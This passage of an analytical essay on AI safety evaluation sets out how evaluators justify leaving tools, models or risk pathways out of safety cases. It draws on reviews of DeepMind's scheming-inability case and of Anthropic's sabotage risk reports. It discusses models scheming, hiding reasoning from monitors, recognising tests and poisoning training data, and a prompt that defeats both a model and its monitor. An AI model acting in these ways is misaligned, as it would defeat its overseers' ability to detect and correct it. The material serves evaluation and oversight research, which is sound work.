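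An evaluator can often find an upper limit on what a complementary tool could add by assuming the tool is perfect. If the tool would supply the answer to one step, the evaluator gives the participant the correct answer and tests the rest of the task. If the result stays below the threshold, this one trial is enough to leave out every tool that only does that step, including tools nobody has built yet. In biology, the evaluator can use a harmless task with the same structure, as Hong and colleagues did.

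McFadyen and colleagues used a similar method to study tools that check answers. In one set of runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was correct, which no real tool could do more accurately. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it, so a good checking tool could make a large difference. On FrontierMath, they added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. An evaluator with a comfortable margin could leave out simple checking tools on FrontierMath. A tool that also explains what is wrong with an answer could help more than this feedback did.

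This method fails when nobody knows the right answer. An evaluator can't supply a perfect design for a weapon no one has made, so the method works better for known weapons. A crude limit may be enough for a model with a wide margin, such as Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's planning trial, but not for one with a narrow margin, such as Opus 4.

### Testing the strongest tool of each kind

A developer could object that nobody can test every tool. Lee and colleagues cite an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Testing every pair would take more than 600,000 trials, and an attacker might combine three or more.

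The evaluator can instead group the tools by what they do, pick the strongest in each group, and give the model all the selected tools at once. This is a dominance argument applied to tools, and it requires one additional set of trials rather than one for every combination. Outside experts can help choose the tools. Lee and colleagues, for example, chose their two from those rated most urgent in an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which RAND has since followed with its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

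This is the best general answer to the objection, but the strongest tool isn't always the one that helps the agent most. Suppose the strongest tool in a group gives a useful result 80% of the time when run correctly, but the agent can run it correctly only 20% of the time. The agent then gets a useful result 16% of the time. With a simpler tool that is useful 50% of the time when run correctly, and that the agent runs correctly 90% of the time, it gets one 45% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose the tool that works best with the agent being tested, which may require a short trial of several.

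Giving the model every tool can also hide a danger. A model with ten unfamiliar tools may choose badly or waste its budget, while an attacker who knows the field would give it only the three it needs. If the model does poorly with all ten, the evaluator should ask an expert to choose a smaller set and then repeat the test. The evaluator may also be unable to get the strongest tool because its owner restricts access or a government keeps it secret. In that case, the perfect-tool method may still give an upper limit on the danger, which a test with the best public tool cannot do.

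The groups may be incomplete, because capable models can make their own tools. In another ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote search programs, planners and small software libraries for individual games. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may also be able to reproduce some functions of restricted biological tools from published papers and open software. An evaluator can allow for this by letting the model write and run code during the test, with enough time to build something useful. But a model that builds nothing dangerous in a day might still be able to build something dangerous in a month, so the evaluator needs to justify the time limit just as they would justify omitting any other multiplier.

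## Documenting an omission and detecting a wrong one

An evaluator who omits a tool, a model or a whole threat is making a claim about it, which others can check only if the evaluator writes it down. Readers of AI evaluations often have to piece such claims together from scattered remarks, as with Anthropic's reasons for trusting its list of sabotage pathways.

### What a record should contain

For each omitted pathway, a usable record gives:

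- the pathway itself, including who would use it and which safeguards would be running
- the ground for leaving it out
- the evidence for that ground
- an upper bound on what the pathway could contribute, in the same unit as the threshold
- the other pathways, models or tools it might interact with
- the person responsible for the decision
- the event that would reopen it.

Waste-repository planners already record each pathway they omit and the reason for omitting it. An upper bound on how much the pathway could contribute is harder to supply, but without one nobody can add up the omissions and compare the total with a cumulative cap.

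The reopening event has to be something a person would notice. "If capabilities increase significantly" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether a new model meets it. A score on a named test is better. The entry also needs to name the person who will watch for the event.

### A specimen entry for a weaker model

Anthropic left Claude Haiku 4.5 out of its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The entry below is invented but uses Anthropic's scores.

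| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pathway | A person with basic scientific training uses Haiku 4.5, which runs without real-time classifiers, to plan how to acquire a known biological weapon |
| Ground | Claude Opus 4, which the trial did cover, is at least as capable at this task |
| Evidence | Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two long virology tasks. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one and at most 0.635 on the other. There is no planning trial of Haiku 4.5 |
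| Bound | Opus 4's average of 63% in the planning trial, against a threshold of 70%. The trial is too small to show that the true figure is below 70% |
| Possible interactions | Specialised biology software; versions of Haiku 4.5 that customers fine-tune on biological data |
| Responsible | The head of biological evaluations, by name |
| Reopen if | Any version of Haiku 4.5 scores 0.80 on either virology task, or a trial finds that a tool adds 7 points to a plan |

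Opus 4 can supply the bound for Haiku 4.5 in this entry, but Claude Sonnet 4 can't, because Haiku 4.5 beat it on a virology task. Sonnet 4 was 28 points below the threshold in the trial, while Opus 4 was only 7 points below. An omitted model has no more demonstrated margin than the model the evaluator compares it with, so the demonstrated margin for Haiku 4.5 is at most 7 points.

Based on the entry, Anthropic was probably right to leave out Haiku 4.5, but the entry doesn't support a rule-out, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a small trial.

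### No credible doubt that could change the conclusion

A record also needs a standard for how much doubt may remain. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases, aims for "indefeasible confidence". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) explains this to mean that no credible doubts remain that could change the conclusion.

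Like the margin test, this standard tolerates doubts that make no difference to the decision. Assurance 2.0 calls a reason for doubt a defeater. Writers and reviewers search a case for defeaters, and the writer must then answer each one. If a doubt remains, someone must assess the resulting risk, report it to the decision-maker and get it accepted.

An omitted pathway is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the model is safe, until the evaluators document evidence that resolves the doubt. If a safety case doesn't cover chemical weapons, for example, a well-supported bound on the model's chemical abilities would resolve it, but merely stating that chemistry is a lower priority would not.

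The standard's weak point is the word "credible", because somebody has to decide which doubts deserve an answer. If the developer decides alone, it can weaken the standard by dismissing doubts it doesn't want to address.

### The review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied the standard to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument was:

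1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm this way.

If the opening premise is true and every harmful route requires both abilities, DeepMind can omit many routes without examining them one by one.

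The reviewers looked for a route that requires neither. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached an important system, without anyone having to hide anything.

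CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while its case is about deliberate harm. A mistake that slips past reviewers doesn't prove that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved. But a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake would face the same checks, so DeepMind needs evidence that those checks would catch it. Barrett and colleagues found only a short passage arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

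They also found that the case's scope was unclear. DeepMind did not specify whether "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and surrounding software, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A reader can't tell which pathways a case omits without knowing which system it covers.

DeepMind's wider safety framework assesses misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment as separate categories. Barrett and colleagues point out that a combination, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming, belongs to none of them. The framework omits this interaction term because of how DeepMind divided up its risks.

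DeepMind listed several defeaters itself but still expected its case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk that each defeater left or explain why that risk was acceptable, so the defeaters remain unresolved under Assurance 2.0.

The review has limits. Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing analysis may exist unpublished. They also believe that behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the model's inner workings. Any current safety case that depends mainly on such tests would fail their standard, which is therefore more useful for finding unanswered doubts than for deciding which model to release.

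Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Anthropic released several models in a similar period in 2026, so reviewers could hardly examine every release this thoroughly.

### When a conclusion lapses

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Developers are trying to build some of the abilities that DeepMind's safety case assumes are absent, because a model that understands its situation is a better product.

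Anthropic's February 2026 report has a table of this kind for sabotage. It lists the claims that the conclusion depends on, with examples of events that would cast doubt on each. Some of these are:

| Claim | Event that would cast doubt on it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards outside the model still work | "a score of greater than 60% on SHADE-Arena", the test of hidden harmful side tasks | Anyone, if Anthropic publishes the score |
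| Monitoring shows how the model behaves | A new model works where a sabotage pathway applies, but "fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility" into it | Anthropic |
| People take part in critical safety work | A model does nearly all of it and "no human experts routinely review the work" in enough depth | Anthropic |
| Progress is gradual | Anthropic fine-tunes a new model with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous one | Anthropic |

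With numbers, these events are easier to recognise than they would be with a phrase like "significantly more capable", which Anthropic's policy on interim reports uses. But outsiders could observe few of these events, so the table is mainly a commitment Anthropic makes to itself.

A trigger also depends on the test behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a stand-alone version of the same analysis, reports that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems. Anthropic told METR privately that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than its published score suggested. This was reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it weakened the trigger. If Anthropic corrects the test and scores fall, a later model dangerous enough to have passed 60% on the old version could stay below 60% on the new one.

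Anthropic's 2025 pilot report relied on the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. METR found that the Opus 4.6 version dropped this condition but still included sabotage at other developers as a pathway. If a rival began using Claude throughout its research, the reason for rating that pathway low would no longer hold, but none of the listed events would trigger a reassessment.

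### Marking what is missing

In the February report, Anthropic marks many of its redactions with footnotes, which usually give protection of intellectual property as the reason. The contents page also lists an appendix that Anthropic redacted in full. Readers therefore know where to ask questions, even though they can't see the text.

METR saw the complete stand-alone analysis and counted five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

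This check covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of the facts it shared only in private. One of those facts was that an automated scan for reinforcement learning tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people do a basic check that the unscanned tasks looked no more worrying than the others, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. That was a good way to handle an omission, but a black bar in the report would also have let readers see that something was missing.

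Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, has proposed that risk reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered". He was sceptical of Anthropic's reports at first but now values them, presuming that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it". The section would let readers test part of that presumption. In February, it could have listed nuclear weapons and cyberattack and given a reason for omitting each.

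The section would need to bound the size of the risks as well as name them, since a long list of unconsidered risks might look thorough without supporting any conclusion about how large they are. It also couldn't include risks that Anthropic had overlooked.

### What METR's reviews found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports assess coverage separately from individual arguments. For the pilot report on Opus 4, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that low risk on all nine listed pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall, and raises no significant issue with the reasoning. In March 2026, METR reached the same conclusion about the list of eight pathways.

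METR was arguably too generous here. Anthropic had not argued that its list was sufficient, and the summer's incidents fell outside it. Comparing the two lists also shows that the pathway "Leaks that Sabotage the AI Developer" disappeared between them. METR did not include its removal among the issues it raised. Anthropic could have explained in one line whether it had merged this pathway with another, judged it small or placed it out of scope.

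METR was more critical of the arguments within the pilot report. It asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. It also found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. That judgement matters for omissions too, because Anthropic assumes in its argument about unlisted pathways that most serious sabotage is complex or requires many actions.

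Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. It investigated only after METR asked for details, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The report's conclusion did not change.

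METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a model that was hiding misaligned goals, because the model might recognise the tests. This uncertainty weakened the case for low risk on three pathways, namely poor performance across safety research, poisoned training data and manipulation of governments. METR's confidence also rested partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, which was that the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

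In its review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR also said the section omitted the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before automating all of it. This criticism remains in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for Anthropic's planned changes. METR therefore did not think the omission changed the conclusion, but Anthropic had not shown that the omission was harmless.

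The problems a reviewer can find depend on the reviewer's access. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, but for the August report it worked only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A reviewer with only the report can find a gap in its argument but is unlikely to discover that a scan failed on 4% of its targets.

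Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews. It redacted nothing from the later one, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Even so, a review offers weaker assurance when the developer can block it, because the public can't know how many reviews were blocked.

### How screening goes wrong

#### Outdated grounds

A reason for an omission can be sound when the evaluator writes it and wrong a few years later. The designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant planned for a tsunami of about three metres. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but it asked for more study instead of building defences. In March 2011 a wave of roughly that height flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

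TEPCO knew about this pathway and set it aside, so the error was in the screening. If TEPCO had recorded the omission and specified what would reopen it, such as any new estimate above the height of the site, it would have had to make a decision in 2008, though not necessarily the right one.

AI evaluators' reasons for omitting a pathway go out of date much sooner. Anthropic thought dangerous hidden goals were very unlikely in Opus 4.6 because it was so similar to Opus 4.5, released only months earlier. But METR, which had private information about how the two models differed in scale and training, thought the changes might be large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one.

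#### Shared causes

In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled equipment that was supposed to provide backup. Engineers knew that plants could burn but had paid too little attention to how a single fire could reach so many systems, so the pathway was closer to being overlooked than to being screened out.

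METR raised a similar possibility about Anthropic's monitors, which are also language models. A prompt that makes a model misbehave might also make the monitor ignore the misbehaviour. Suppose the prompt has a 1% chance of working on the model, and the monitor normally misses 10% of bad actions. If the failures are independent, the chance of undetected misbehaviour is 0.1%. If the monitor always fails when the prompt works on the model, the chance is 1%, and an evaluator who assumed independence and used a cut-off of 0.5% would have wrongly omitted the pathway.

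#### A safeguard that is not there

For eleven months, a setting kept Anthropic's biological classifiers from running on contractors' conversations. The same setting stopped the logging, so nobody could have discovered the problem by reviewing the logs. The Next Web reports that the setting was meant only for internal use.

Anthropic had not considered this pathway, let alone screened it out, so no cut-off, cap or dominance argument could have helped.

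A second safeguard, the vetting of contractors by outside vendors, was also weak. Many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. An evaluator who counted vetting as a backup for the classifiers would therefore have been relying on an unreliable check as well as on classifiers that were absent.

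Limited access can also fail as a ground for omitting a pathway, so a developer has to test the claim that few people can reach a model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was not publicly available and was running without blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned only from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks.

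A developer can test coverage directly by sending a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every route to the model and checking that the classifier blocks and records it. A developer can also look for routes with suspiciously few alerts. Anthropic's later search flagged roughly one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. That search used a different method from the classifiers, but months without alerts on a platform with this much traffic should still have raised questions.

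#### Authors who want a favourable result

Developers have an interest in finding their own models safe, and Barrett and colleagues warn that this can affect a safety case without anyone acting dishonestly. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher shows how. According to METR, three first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, leaving no one who said the model could soon replace such a researcher.

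The five may have misunderstood the question, and following up on surprising answers is sensible, but METR was concerned that the follow-up put pressure on them. A fairer procedure would also have questioned some of the people who gave the reassuring answer. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic knew about these doubts, though not about the contractor gap, and its summary omitted them.

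Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section of the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes and called the section candid, but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction.

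Anthropic also raised the misalignment rating, after senior staff had argued for and against doing so. A company that cared only about appearances probably would not have done this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

### Auditing a random sample

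An evaluator can measure how reliable the screening is by choosing some omitted pathways at random and assessing them in full:

1. Number every entry in the record of omissions.
2. Decide in advance what counts as an error, such as a contribution above the recorded bound.
3. Choose entries with a random number generator.
4. Give them to people who took no part in the screening.
5. After any error, reassess every other entry that relies on the same ground.

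If a fraction *p* of the omissions are wrong, the chance that checking 20 independently drawn omissions finds no error is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 13.9%. About one omission in seven could still be wrong after 20 checks that find no error.

| Draws without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A short list needs fewer draws, because the evaluator can avoid picking the same entry twice. If the evaluator draws 20 different entries from a record of 40 and finds them all correct, at most 4 of the 40 (10%) are likely to be wrong, at the same confidence level.

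These figures hold only if a full assessment always detects an error. If it detects only 70% of errors, the bound after 20 clean independent draws rises from 14% to 20%. Auditors who share the original evaluators' training and assumptions may miss the same things.

A low error rate also doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right. Suppose a record has 100 entries and one is wrong by enough to overturn a rule-out. A random sample of 20 will miss that entry 80% of the time. The evaluator should therefore fully assess the entries with the worst possible outcomes or the weakest bounds, and sample at random from the rest.

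An evaluator can afford full assessment when it means running automated tests, but 20 trials with human participants would cost more than the original evaluation. For pathways that are expensive to assess, an evaluator might audit two or three entries per report and combine the results over several years. The combined figure would show how reliable the evaluator's past judgement was, but that judgement might be less reliable for new models.

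The audit samples only from pathways on the list, so it could not have picked the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had not considered. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers write their own list of pathways before reading the developer's, so that they aren't limited to what the developer thought of.

In Anthropic's investigation of the contractor conversations, 378 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts came from testers deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Staff read 30 of these, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. At 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning. There were probably far fewer, because testers had a legitimate reason to write such prompts, but the sample alone does not show this.

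Reading flagged transcripts can't show what the search missed, and a random sample of the unflagged ones would probably miss rare misuse. If one exchange in a million were misuse, the 133 million exchanges would include about 133 cases, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including any.
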